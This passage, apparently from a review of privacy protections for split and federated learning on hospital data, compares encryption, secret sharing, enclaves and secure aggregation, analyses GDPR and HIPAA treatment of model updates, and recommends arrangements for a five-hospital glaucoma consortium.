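- The client's last part only turns scores into probabilities, so the output gradient for each patient is p − y. By the sign rule, its one negative entry reveals the heartbeat type.
- After each update, the client decrypts the server's weights and returns them. The server therefore knows the weights before and after a plain gradient descent step, which is enough to work out the weight gradient that the client was supposed to withhold.

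The table shows the cost of one pass through the training data, on two sets of heart recordings in batches of four.

| Data | Protection | Time (seconds) | Traffic (Gb) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | None | 8.6 | 0.033 | 88.1% |
| MIT-BIH | *Split Ways* | 50,318 | 37,840 | 85.3% |
| MIT-BIH | Nguyen and colleagues | 8,101 | 240 | 83.5% |
| PTB-XL | None | 15.6 | 0.317 | 67.7% |
| PTB-XL | *Split Ways* | 72,534 | 115,640 | 65.4% |
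| PTB-XL | Nguyen and colleagues | 100,061 | 2,625 | 58.7% |

On MIT-BIH, the newer protocol took about 950 times as long as unprotected split learning and sent about 7,000 times as much data. Ten passes would take more than 22 hours instead of a minute and a half, even though the network is small enough to train on one ordinary computer. Using batches of 64 cut the time per pass to 987 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.1%.

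Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues (2024) give a formal security proof for their encrypted split-learning system, *CURE*, assuming the server follows the protocol. They point out that no earlier encrypted split-learning system came with one. In *CURE*, the server runs the first layers and the client holds the labels and runs the last ones, which is the reverse of the usual layout. The server's weights and the gradients it receives stay encrypted throughout. Clinics would also need to use the option to encrypt the records, because otherwise the server would hold their patients' raw data.

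The server can also do more of the computation this way. On PTB-XL, one pass with one encrypted layer took 5.3 hours on six processor cores, compared with 20.2 hours for *Split Ways*. On 40 cores, the pass took 44 minutes. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all four networks, but Kanpak's team simulated the encryption errors in those tests instead of training fully encrypted networks to the end.

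The time saved for the client is less impressive. On the heart-recording network, the client saved time compared with training the whole network itself without encryption only when the server ran at least four layers. The system also supports only one client. Several hospitals would need a way to manage keys jointly and guard against malformed updates, which Kanpak and colleagues leave to future work.

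### Sharing the computation between two servers

Secure multi-party computation splits values between servers instead of encrypting them. A clinic can split an activation of 7 into 20 for one server and −13 for another. If both servers multiply their share by 3, they get 60 and −39, which add up to the right answer, 21, although neither server has seen the 7. Steps that aren't simple sums require the servers to exchange messages. The review *Oops!... They Stole it Again* rates this approach's traffic as high and gives delay as its main limitation.

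Function secret sharing reduces the traffic by splitting the function between the servers instead of the data. Suppose the clinic hides the 7 by adding a mask of 20 and sends 27 to both servers. To multiply the original number by 3, the servers need 3u − 60, where u is the masked number. One server gets 2u + 15 and calculates 69, while the other gets u − 75 and calculates −48. The results add up to 21. The published protocols use more complex versions of this method for the step that turns negative numbers into zero, and ordinary secret sharing for the weighted sums.

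Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2024), in *Make Split, not Hijack*, were the first to combine the method with split learning. The activations stayed hidden, but the clinic had to give the servers its labels. *Split Happens*, by the same team, uses the U-shaped layout, so the labels stay at the clinic. The table compares ten passes of ordinary and protected U-shaped training on a small network with four main layers.

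| Images | Time, unprotected | Time, protected | Traffic, unprotected | Traffic, protected | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 min | 171 min | 692 MB | 1,434 MB | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 min | 362 min | 694 MB | 2,660 MB | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 min | 570 min | 578 MB | 2,217 MB | 65.8% | 45.8% |

The traffic is far more manageable than with homomorphic encryption, but training still took about 120 to 475 times as long. The 20-point loss on CIFAR-10 seems inconsistent with the paper's claim of only a small drop in accuracy. Function secret sharing may not have caused the loss, because AriaNN, an older system that applies it to the whole network without splitting it, reached 65.6% accuracy on the same images, though it was much slower, at 2,234 minutes. All of these tests ran on one desktop computer, so they don't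 include communication delays between servers in different places.

The scheme protects the clinics' data only if the operators of its two servers don't cooperate. A researcher who controls both servers can combine their shares and recover what the clinic hid. A consortium would need an independent organisation to run the second server, such as another university or a hospital's own computing department.

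Khan and colleagues say their protocol stops a malicious server from hijacking the clinic's layers, but their proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, which a hijacking server by definition does not. A server acting alone would find hijacking much harder if it held only half of the function, but that doesn't prove hijacking is impossible.

### Running the server's code inside secure hardware

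A trusted hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The server's layers run inside the enclave on decrypted numbers. This avoids the approximations and most of the slowdown of homomorphic encryption, and allows networks of any design.

Clinics need to know that they are sending activations to a real enclave. In a process called remote attestation, the processor uses a built-in key to sign a statement describing the code that the enclave is running. Each clinic checks the statement, then sends its activations encrypted so that only that enclave can read them. In federated learning, the enclave could do much less. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested using a trusted platform only for the code that exchanges keys at the start of secure aggregation, which is short enough for outsiders to audit.

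Attestation proves which program an enclave is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the researcher's code saves every patient's activations to a file, the enclave will still run it and produce a valid attestation. The clinics must therefore inspect the code, build it themselves and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the signed statement.

Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, which are traces that a computation leaves outside the protected memory. For example, a language model looks up each word of a note in a table. The machine's owner may be able to see which part of memory the program reads and infer the word, even though the contents of memory are encrypted.

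Some attacks have broken the protection of enclaves more directly. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 used a flaw in Intel processors to read data inside enclaves and extract the keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an ordinary program as a protected one. Intel issued fixes. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 used a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory to extract attestation keys on newer Intel systems and, on AMD systems, signing keys belonging to software running inside the protected area. Manufacturers generally treat such attacks as outside what enclaves are meant to stop, because they require physical access.

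A researcher who keeps the server in a university laboratory has physical access to it, which weakens the enclave's protection. The enclave would protect clinics better if a cloud company ran the machine and the researcher could reach it only over the network. The clinics would then have to trust the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware and the manufacturer to have designed the processor well.

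### The finished model

Secure aggregation, encryption and enclaves all protect numbers during computation, but someone must be able to read the trained network to use it for diagnosis. If the researcher receives that network, membership attacks on it work just as well as if the hospitals had sent everything unprotected. Kanpak and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks by the model's later users from their security claims.

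The only way to reduce that leak is to limit what the network learns about each patient, for example with differential privacy. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each of four hospitals can add half as much noise as it would need alone for differential privacy, and the total still contains enough to protect every patient. But a hospital that colludes with the server can subtract its own share of the noise, so a cautious consortium would have each member add somewhat more.

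## Whether activations, updates and trained models count as patient data in law

A clinic that trains a network with a central server keeps its records on site, but a server that can rebuild a record from the messages it receives has in effect received the record. If the law treats those messages as patient data, the clinic has disclosed health data and needs the same legal permission as it would to send the record itself. If the law treats them as anonymous, the server's operator can keep, reuse and share them with few restrictions. Neither HIPAA nor the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, mentions activations, gradients or weights, so hospitals and regulators have to apply definitions that lawmakers wrote for ordinary records.

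### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, tried to answer this question for a planned hospital project and published its reasoning in March 2023 as *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* ("Federated machine learning between two care providers"). Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. IMY advised them in workshops during autumn 2022 as part of a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority gives guidance on a real project and publishes its conclusions so that others can learn from them.

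The providers built an ordinary federated learning system with a central server, designed for tables of each provider's own patients with variables such as sex, age and length of stay. They used no real patient data in it.

IMY first concluded that each provider could probably train lawfully on its own patients' data. Swedish law lets care providers use patient data to improve the quality of their services, and a second law, on health care in general, requires them to do this quality work. The second law's official commentary dates from the mid-1990s and doesn't cover AI, but IMY argued that what counts as quality work can change as technology does.

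It then asked whether the providers would be disclosing patient data to each other. They had told IMY that the local weights might "remember" training data, and described two attacks, both of which need only the finished network and the attacker's own training data:

- In the membership inference attack, one provider feeds real and invented patients into the network and trains a second model on the results to recognise which kinds of patient were in the training data. It then removes its own patients from the list. Everyone in the data has heart failure, so a match would reveal a diagnosis.
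- In the model inversion attack, the provider starts with arbitrary values and changes them until the network predicts a readmission risk close to 100%. It then infers that such a patient was probably in the data.

The providers estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks of work, and might then succeed in some cases. In its English summary, IMY called the attacks "possible, albeit cumbersome" and concluded that the two providers would be disclosing personal data to each other.

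IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, thought the GDPR might permit the disclosure of patient data between providers as a task in the public interest, but it found more obstacles in Swedish law. The Swedish rule on quality work covers a provider's own services, and it is uncertain whether it extends to sharing data with another provider. Patient data are also generally secret, and a public hospital needs statutory support to disclose them. IMY did not assess whether any exception to secrecy applied or analyse who was legally responsible for the central server.

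The technical basis for the finding was thin. Nobody ran either attack, and the inversion attack, as IMY described it, proves little. A predicted risk near 100% shows only that the network predicts such a patient is likely to return, and any number of invented patients could get the same score. Membership inference is a more serious concern because it has since worked well on small medical datasets.

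IMY's reasoning applies at least as strongly to the server. IMY noted that the local weights might carry personal data to the server. The server receives each provider's weights directly, whereas the other provider would have to work them out from the combined weights.

### What followed in Sweden

Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended after the review, and they regard it as an example of how an uncertain risk can stop useful work. Their experiments on image networks suggest that reconstructing records from updates is harder than early papers implied. But they describe IMY's concern as gradient inversion, while the attacks in IMY's report use the finished network. Their results therefore don't show that IMY overrated the risk in this project. A better objection is that IMY treated the possibility of extracting data as disclosure without weighing how likely anyone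 was to extract it.

IMY left added protections for others to examine. In 2023, Brännvall, Linge and Östman measured how differential privacy and homomorphic encryption affect the balance between privacy and usefulness in standard models (*Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data*). Of the two, only differential privacy would hinder the attacks in IMY's report, because those attacks use the finished network, which both providers receive anyway.

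A government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, discussed the pilot in June 2026. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* ("A stronger capacity for modern data sharing"), its report, points out that nobody tested other protections alongside federated learning, and that doing so might have changed IMY's conclusion. The inquiry wants public bodies to use such technology more. Only 23 of the 38 bodies it surveyed replied, and two of those used federated learning.

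Valadi's team cite the inquiry as evidence that Sweden's position has shifted. The tone has changed, and IMY now describes privacy-enhancing technology as a possible safeguard, but the law has changed much less. The inquiry states that the technology gives nobody a right to share data. If the recipient can identify patients or recreate their records, the hospital still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and support in secrecy law. The inquiry also warns that sharing a model can mean sharing personal data, citing IMY's 2023 report.

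Sweden added a broad exception to official secrecy in December 2025, but it is for fighting crime, fraud and wrongful payments. An older exception lets a public body hand secret data to someone who only stores or processes them on its behalf. That might cover a company that runs the server for the hospitals, but probably not a researcher who wants the network for their own study.

IMY has continued its sandbox. One example is *Vidarebehandling av personuppgifter i vårdnadsärenden för att träna en AI-modell* (2025), on reusing data from child-custody cases to train a model. In a 2026 report to the government, IMY and E-hälsomyndigheten, the national eHealth agency, wrote that legal guidance on health data needs to expand.

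### The GDPR's test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Organisations may not process data about health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or research under a law with suitable safeguards. The regulation does not apply to anonymous information.

Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the organisation or by anyone else. The assessment takes into account the cost, the time required, the available technology and how it is developing.

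The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in *Breyer* (2016) when it considered whether website visitors' changing internet addresses were personal data for the German government bodies that logged them. The Court held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. But the addresses could still be personal data, because after a cyberattack the government could lawfully get a visitor's name with the help of the authorities and the internet provider.

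Activations or updates sent to a server are personal data for its operator only if the operator can both recover information about a patient and work out who the patient is. Most attack papers cover only the first condition. If the operator reconstructs a scan without a name, the scan is personal data for them only if they can connect it to someone, just as if the clinic had sent the scan with the name removed.

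In membership inference, the attacker already knows who the person is and tries to find out whether their data was used in training. An update can therefore reveal personal data even if it is useless for reconstruction, like those in Raggio's brain-scan consortium.

### Whose means count

The Court's most important recent ruling on the test is *EDPS v SRB*, of 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code instead of a name, and only the Board could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, objected that the Board had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

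The Court rejected the view that coded data are always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the recipient cannot identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the data, and it could. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide the remaining points.

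The ruling concerned the parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the two the same way. A clinic's duty to inform is therefore fairly clear. The clinic knows which patient produced each activation, so it should tell patients about the server even if the server's operator could never identify them.

Whether the messages on the server count as personal data depends on who runs it. Suppose a cloud company and a university researcher receive the same update. The company has no medical images and doesn't know the network's purpose. The researcher designed the network and has pilot data from one of the clinics, and perhaps access to its patient list. The same numbers could be anonymous for the company and personal data for the researcher. The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about vehicle identification numbers, that data can become personal when an organisation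 makes them available to someone with the means to identify people. A clinic therefore has to consider what the recipient knows when it assesses whether its messages are personal data.

### Applying the test to each kind of message

None of these judgments was about a neural network, so what follows is an application of settled principles to an open question.

Vanilla split learning gives the clinics the weakest case for anonymity. The server receives a separate row of activations for each patient with the diagnosis attached, so anonymity depends only on whether the patient can be identified. Identification is even easier in the vertical version, where the server holds linked information about each patient from several institutions. Computing power is no real obstacle to reconstruction either, since attacks such as SDAR need little of it.

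U-shaped split learning removes the label but not the row for each patient, and the server can often infer the label anyway.

A federated update is harder to classify, because the risk of reconstructing patient data from it depends heavily on how many patients' records were used to compute it. In that respect, a large hospital's update may well be anonymous, while a small clinic's may not be. Recital 26 also takes technological developments into account, so updates stored on a server for ten years have a weaker claim to anonymity than updates deleted after each round. The Swedish inquiry, too, treats how long a recipient holds data as relevant.

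Encryption strengthens the argument that the messages are not personal data in the hands of the server's operator. If only the clinics hold the key, the operator has no reasonably likely means of reading the messages, which may be enough under *EDPS v SRB*. The inquiry takes the same approach to Swedish secrecy law, and considers that a hospital has not disclosed encrypted data if the recipient is technically unable to break the encryption. The clinics still process personal data when they compute and encrypt the messages.

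The legal effect of a promise not to re-identify patients is less clear. *Breyer* treats a means of identification as unlikely to be used if the law forbids it, but the Court has not said whether a contract between a clinic and a researcher has the same effect. Sweden bans re-identification in official statistics, and the inquiry considered extending the ban to all data that public bodies share. It decided against this, partly because the ban would need so many exceptions that it might become ineffective.

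Even if the messages from the clinics were anonymous to the server, a researcher could still have duties under the GDPR. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and several organisations can be joint controllers. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 2018 that a joint controller need not have access to the data. A researcher who chooses the task, the variables and the network, and has the clinics train it on their patients' data, could therefore share responsibility for that training without being able to read the messages.

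### When a trained network is anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed finished models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board concluded that regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used:

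- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data, even by accident, through queries to the model.

The developer has to be able to show this. The Board listed relevant evidence, such as how the developer selected and reduced the data, whether the training method limits memorisation, how well the model resists known attacks, and what documentation exists. The attacks it named include membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction. It also noted that a publicly available model needs more testing than one that only an organisation's own staff can use.

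Some regulators had taken a more relaxed view. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. On that view, regulators would have to look at a model's outputs instead. The Board's approach has more weight across the EU and better fits the evidence on small medical networks. In Knolle's audit of medical datasets, attacks on average did little better than guessing, but some patients were easy to detect. A consortium that reported only an average score would therefore have a weak argument that its network was anonymous.

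If the network is personal data, giving it to another hospital is a further disclosure, and patients' rights extend to it. *AI and federated learning*, a guide for drug developers by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists as an advantage that a patient's withdrawal of consent affects only the local site. But it also warns that locally trained models may still contain personal data. If one does, the withdrawal affects more than that site, because deleting the patient's record there would not remove its influence from a network that other hospitals already have.

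The Board also considered models that a developer had trained unlawfully. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, and the earlier violation shouldn't make that use unlawful. If it still contains personal data, the violation may affect whether others can lawfully use it. A hospital joining a consortium therefore has reason to ask whether the other members had a legal basis for sharing their updates.

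### Regulators on federated learning

The most direct European guidance is a June 2025 joint briefing by the EDPS and the Spanish regulator, AEPD. The regulators warn against assuming that either the exchanged updates or the trained model are anonymous (EDPS and AEPD, 2025). They ask controllers to decide case by case, before the system starts, whether anyone could use the messages to extract information about a person in the training data. If so, safeguards must be in place and the people concerned should know about the risk.

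They think reconstruction from gradients and weights works for only a fraction of the training data and may be impossible in most cases. They also expect federated learning to help hospitals justify sensitive projects in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. Their optimism is reasonable for a large hospital's updates, but their guidance covers federated learning, so a split-learning consortium could not rely on it to justify sending activations for each patient.

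Norway's regulator reached a similar view in 2022, after a sandbox project in which banks planned to train a shared anti-money-laundering model. According to the Swedish inquiry, the regulator judged the risk of recreating personal data from the models to be low, but hard to assess because the technique was new.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has covered federated learning in its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies since 2023. The ICO warns that updates can expose training data indirectly and suggests combining federated learning with other protections. In its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, it recommends a "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people in the data using public sources. The Swedish inquiry notes that the test leaves out break-ins and other crimes.

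This test suits a published table of statistics much better than a message to a server. The researcher who runs the server is a specialist, knows the network's design and may hold similar scans. If an ordinary intruder failed to make sense of 4,096 activations, a clinic would learn nothing about what that researcher could do with them. It would learn more from having an expert with the researcher's knowledge attack the messages.

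### A proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission presented this as following the Court's case law. In February 2026 the Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, arguing that it goes further than the case law and would narrow people's protection.

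The proposal was still pending in June 2026, when the Swedish inquiry gave this as one reason for not proposing national rules on re-identification. If lawmakers adopted it as drafted, a server operator who could not invert activations would have a stronger argument that the activations were not personal data, even if the operator later gave them to someone who could invert them. The change would help a researcher with suitable data and skills much less.

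### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, creates a separate route for researchers who want to reuse health data, who will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Researchers then work inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that the access body supervises, and may download only non-personal data. Patients can opt out. As adopted, most of these rules apply from March 2029, and they extend to some other kinds of data, including genetic data, in 2031.

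Under this system, a network's weights can leave the secure environment only if they are not personal data. The same would apply to activations or updates if a consortium trained across several environments and sent them to a server outside. If they are personal data, the server has to be inside a secure environment too. The regulation doesn't specify how an access body should check millions of weights for traces of patient data.

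The regulation also forbids researchers to re-identify patients. Because this prohibition is in law rather than in a contract, it could support an argument under *Breyer* that identification is not reasonably likely. This argument is limited because the German government bodies in *Breyer* also faced legal restrictions on getting the visitors' names, and the Court still found that they had a lawful way to get them.

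Preparations are at an early stage. In Sweden, IVO, the health and social care inspectorate, has reported to the government on the tasks the regulation would give it and their cost. The inquiry proposed that two other agencies explore whether privacy-enhancing technology can support the opt-out. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) describes Health Data Bank, a Swedish platform designed to comply with the regulation. Its developers found that combining differential privacy with secure aggregation gave a significantly better balance between privacy and usefulness, which is consistent with the calculations for sharing the noise among hospitals.

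### HIPAA's two routes to de-identified data

HIPAA is narrower than the GDPR. It applies to health care providers, insurers and data clearing houses, known as covered entities, and to the contractors that handle patient information for them. It protects health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one. It no longer restricts information that has been de-identified, which a covered entity can do in two ways.

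The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, most dates, record numbers, biometric identifiers and full-face photographs. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

Activations and gradients are hard to judge against this list. They have no name or date field for the hospital to delete, so on a literal reading they might already count as de-identified. But if a server can reconstruct a patient's retinal photograph from the activations, they still contain the biometric information in another form. The last item on the list, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code", might cover activations that are unique to one patient, though it is far from clear that its drafters had this in mind.

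Under the US health department's 2012 guidance, knowing about published re-identification methods in general does not count as actual knowledge about a particular dataset. A hospital could apparently know of every published attack and still rely on Safe Harbor, so the condition about actual knowledge helps less than it might seem to.

Applying the checklist before training is sounder. If the hospital strips the 18 identifiers from its records first, even a perfect reconstruction gives the server only a de-identified record. This works well for tables of laboratory values but less well for retinal photographs or notes, where the network may learn from the identifying detail itself.

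The second route, Expert Determination, suits the problem much better. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could use the information, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient, and must document the analysis. The result depends on who receives the information, much as it does under *EDPS v SRB*. The expert could run attacks with the researcher's knowledge of the network, test several batch sizes, and calculate the limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference.

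The 2012 guidance sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk, and it discusses fields in records, not model updates. It mentions that some experts certify data for a limited time because technology changes. This would be a sensible practice for activations, since better attacks keep appearing.

### Limited data sets and business associates

Researchers can also receive a limited data set, from which the hospital has removed 16 direct identifiers but kept details such as dates, towns and postcodes. It remains protected health information. The recipient must sign a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact the patients.

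A limited data set, too, is defined as a record with certain fields removed. If the clinics train on limited data sets, they can reasonably share the activations under the same agreement. If they train on full records, they have no clear way to show that the activations contain only what a limited data set may contain. A researcher who inverted the activations to look at the scans, without trying to learn whose they were, also might not have broken the standard promise not to identify patients.

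The purpose of the training decides which other rules apply. A business associate is a contractor that handles patient information on a covered entity's behalf, under a contract that limits what it may do. HIPAA allows it to combine information from several hospitals to analyse those hospitals' operations. A company that ran the server for a readmission model like the Swedish one, as a quality project for the hospitals, would fit this description. Training the same network to produce general knowledge is research, which does not by itself make anyone a business associate. For research, the hospitals would need each patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or a limited data set, unless the messages are de-identified.

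Under the US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores encrypted patient information for a hospital is a business associate even if it has no key. By the same reasoning, a company whose server computes on homomorphically encrypted activations for hospitals would probably need a business associate contract. In the EU, those encrypted activations might not be personal data in the company's hands.

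## Choosing an arrangement and holding the central party to account

Suppose five hospitals hold retinal photographs of 20,000 patients in total, with 8,000 at the largest hospital and 300 at the smallest. A university researcher has designed a network to detect glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and offers to run the server. The researcher also has a public collection of retinal photographs and 200 pilot photographs, labelled with patient numbers, from the largest hospital. Nobody has reason to distrust the researcher, but the hospitals must still choose how to train the network and agree on what they will be able to check.

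The harm from a leak depends partly on whether someone could identify the patient from a reconstructed photograph. In *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*, Azizi, Scherer and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether two retinal photographs came from the same person, using 30,836 photographs of 4,500 people. The error rate was 4.4% at the setting where false matches and missed matches were equally common. Cropping the photographs to the optic disc and a narrow rim around it raised the rate only to 5.5%.

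Matching works only if the attacker has another photograph of the same person. At a 4.4% error rate, comparing one photograph with those of 8,000 patients would produce about 350 false matches, but comparing it with the researcher's 200 pilot photographs would produce only about nine. The error rate would probably be higher for reconstructions, which are blurrier than real photographs. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy* reports that the American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating retinal images as biometric identifiers in clinical research. Image quality varies, and the retina changes with age and disease. That advice is reasonable for a researcher with no other photographs of the patients, but this researcher has the pilot photographs.

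### Six arrangements compared

The hospitals could use split learning, federated learning or a central secure research environment. With the third option, they would copy the photographs, without names, into a controlled computer system run by an independent organisation. The researcher would work inside that system and could take out only results that the operator had checked.

The table shows what each arrangement exposes, assuming that the server's operator knows the network's design and has similar photographs, and that the hospitals add any noise themselves before masking their updates. For the secure environment, "server" means the organisation that operates it.

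| Arrangement | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Another hospital | User of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla split learning | Every diagnosis; approximate photographs | The same, perhaps with slightly clearer photographs | Shared first layers; typical examples of others' photographs | Whether some patients took part |
| U-shaped split learning | Approximate photographs; many diagnoses by inference | The same, perhaps with slightly clearer photographs | Shared first and last layers; possibly typical examples | Whether some patients took part |
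| Plain federated learning | Each hospital's mix of diagnoses; who took part; photographs if an update covers very few patients | Possibly exact records, if the hospitals accept altered weights | The network after each round, and clues to who took part | Whether some patients took part |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The sum of the five updates | One hospital's update, if it can fake members or send hospitals different weights | The sum of the other four updates | Whether some patients took part |
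| The same with differential privacy | The sum with noise | At worst, one hospital's update with only that hospital's noise | The sum of the other four with their noise | Participation, within the limit that epsilon sets |
| Secure research environment | All photographs and diagnoses, without names | The same, and it could copy them out | Nothing, unless it has access | Whether some patients took part |

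Vanilla split learning is hard to justify here because it gives the server every diagnosis, and the U-shaped version would train the same network without doing so. The U-shaped version still sends a separate message about each patient. Split learning mainly appeals because it reduces the hospitals' computing, which may matter little for a funded study. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) describes training a neural network on 8,104 heart CT scans across eight German university hospitals, where every site bought the same machine and ran the whole network itself.

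The operator of the secure environment sees the most data, but this arrangement may be safer than sending activations to the researcher's laboratory because the operator has no stake in the research and can log whatever the researcher opens. But one break-in could expose all 20,000 patients, whereas EDPS and AEPD consider it very unlikely that a single breach would expose all the training data when nobody stores it centrally. The hospitals would also need legal permission to pool the photographs.

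For these five hospitals, federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy is the best starting point. Secure aggregation masks the hospitals' updates to hide them from the server, while differential privacy adds noise to limit what the finished network reveals. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of federated training to prioritise people for HIV tests, treats secure aggregation as an optional layer that leaves the differential privacy guarantee unchanged.

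The noise may reduce accuracy too much, as it did on Ziller's set of about 10,000 skin photographs, and this consortium has only 20,000 patients. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the settings on similar public data first and choosing the lowest epsilon that still gives a useful network. If no acceptable epsilon works, it advises reconsidering the network, the need for sensitive data, or the use of federated learning. The hospitals could then use the secure environment, or add less noise and keep the finished network among themselves.

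### Who designs the network and who runs the server

The researcher should design the network, and someone else should run the server, so that the updates never reach the person who understands them best and has photographs to compare them with. The researcher also could not be blamed for a leak from a server they had no access to. According to *Federated learning frameworks*, the server that combines the updates can be an independent machine or one at a participating site. An independent machine is better, because a hospital that hosts the server can combine what arrives there with its knowledge of its own update.

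In the German study, the server sat behind a firewall at Heidelberg, one of the participating sites. Tölle's team assumed an "honest environment" because the hospitals knew one another and shared a research goal. They encrypted all traffic in transit, required passwords and accepted connections only from approved addresses. These measures protect against outsiders but don't stop the server's operator from reading the model updates. The team left differential privacy and encrypted computation to future work.

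Bottomly and colleagues, two of whom work at the chipmaker Nvidia, base their framework on Nvidia's federated learning software and the early work of a US National Cancer Institute network. They assume that one "prime site" sets up the network and is responsible for the model. For high-risk data, they want the people in its key administrative roles to be "highly trusted and reviewed". Vetting these people makes deliberate misuse less likely, but it doesn't limit what someone who steals an administrator's password could read.

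If the researcher has to run the server, the hospitals could encrypt their updates so that the server can add them up without being able to read them or their total. Bottomly's team cite an Nvidia test in which this made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger. Five hospitals with good connections could probably manage that, but the encryption only protects the updates from the researcher if the researcher doesn't hold the decryption key.

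Separating the designer from the operator also makes the legal roles clearer. The GDPR distinguishes controllers from processors, which handle personal data on a controller's instructions. Jacquemin (2026) notes in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that the central server's operator can be either, depending on who makes the decisions. In this consortium, the researcher and the hospitals would probably be joint controllers, while an independent operator that followed their written instructions would be a processor.

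### What each hospital can inspect

Hospitals will probably disagree with the researcher over whether to allow "bring-your-own-code", where the lead site sends its own programs to run on the other hospitals' machines. Bottomly and colleagues describe this dispute. Hospital administrators may see the practice as a threat to their patients' data, but if they forbid it, the lead site has to wait for each hospital's staff to install every change. The researcher also takes a risk, because a compromised hospital could copy or alter the code.

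A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to publish numbered versions of the software and for one hospital with a capable technical team to review each one. The other hospitals could then check that their copy has the same digital fingerprint as the reviewed version before their own staff install it. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed versions of code and data, mainly so that teams can find errors and reproduce results. Records of those versions would also show whether someone had changed the software without approval.

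Reviewing the code before training doesn't cover the weights, which change every round. Each hospital's software should compare fingerprints of the weights directly with the other hospitals' software, and reject weights with suspicious patterns such as many identical neurons. Before sending an update, it should check that the update has the agreed form and covers enough patients. In the German network, hospital computers had to start every connection and request new work from the server, so the server could not trigger anything without a hospital noticing. This control is useful, but a hospital can still fetch and run a harmful model.

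If the hospitals chose split learning, they would also have to check the gradients the server returns. A server that hijacks their layers ignores the diagnoses, so a hospital could occasionally send a batch with false diagnoses and check whether the gradients change as they should, though a careful attacker might anticipate this. In the U-shaped version, the hospital calculates the loss itself, so it would notice if the network never got better at finding glaucoma.

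### Setting minimum numbers of patients and hospitals

The minimum size of each update should be set in patients, because one person may have many photographs. Azizi's collection has almost seven per person, partly because the team required at least two photographs of each eye they included. At that rate, a batch of 100 photographs might cover only about 15 people. The hospitals could require, for example, at least 100 patients per update, and their own software should enforce this minimum so that the server cannot lower it.

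The smallest hospital would then train on a third of its patients at a time. Dataset sizes varied more in the German network, where one hospital had 3,001 scans and another had 20. Each hospital made ten passes through its data before sending an update, so each update from the smaller one was based on at most 20 scans. Ten passes make it harder to reconstruct a scan, but they give the network more opportunity to memorise such a small set. A consortium could leave such a hospital out of training and still let it use and test the network.

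Secure aggregation also needs a minimum number of hospitals in every round. If the server might lie about which hospitals have dropped out, at least four of these five must take part. The hospitals' computers should refuse to continue a round with fewer.

Hiding individual updates makes it harder to spot a hospital with faulty data, so each hospital should test the shared network on its own patients. Ellrott and colleagues propose a fairness audit that reports performance for each site and patient group. The audit would stop training if gaps in performance grew beyond agreed limits, and would flag hospitals that contribute rare cases but get a poor network in return. A small hospital should report its results with margins of error and leave out groups of only a few patients.

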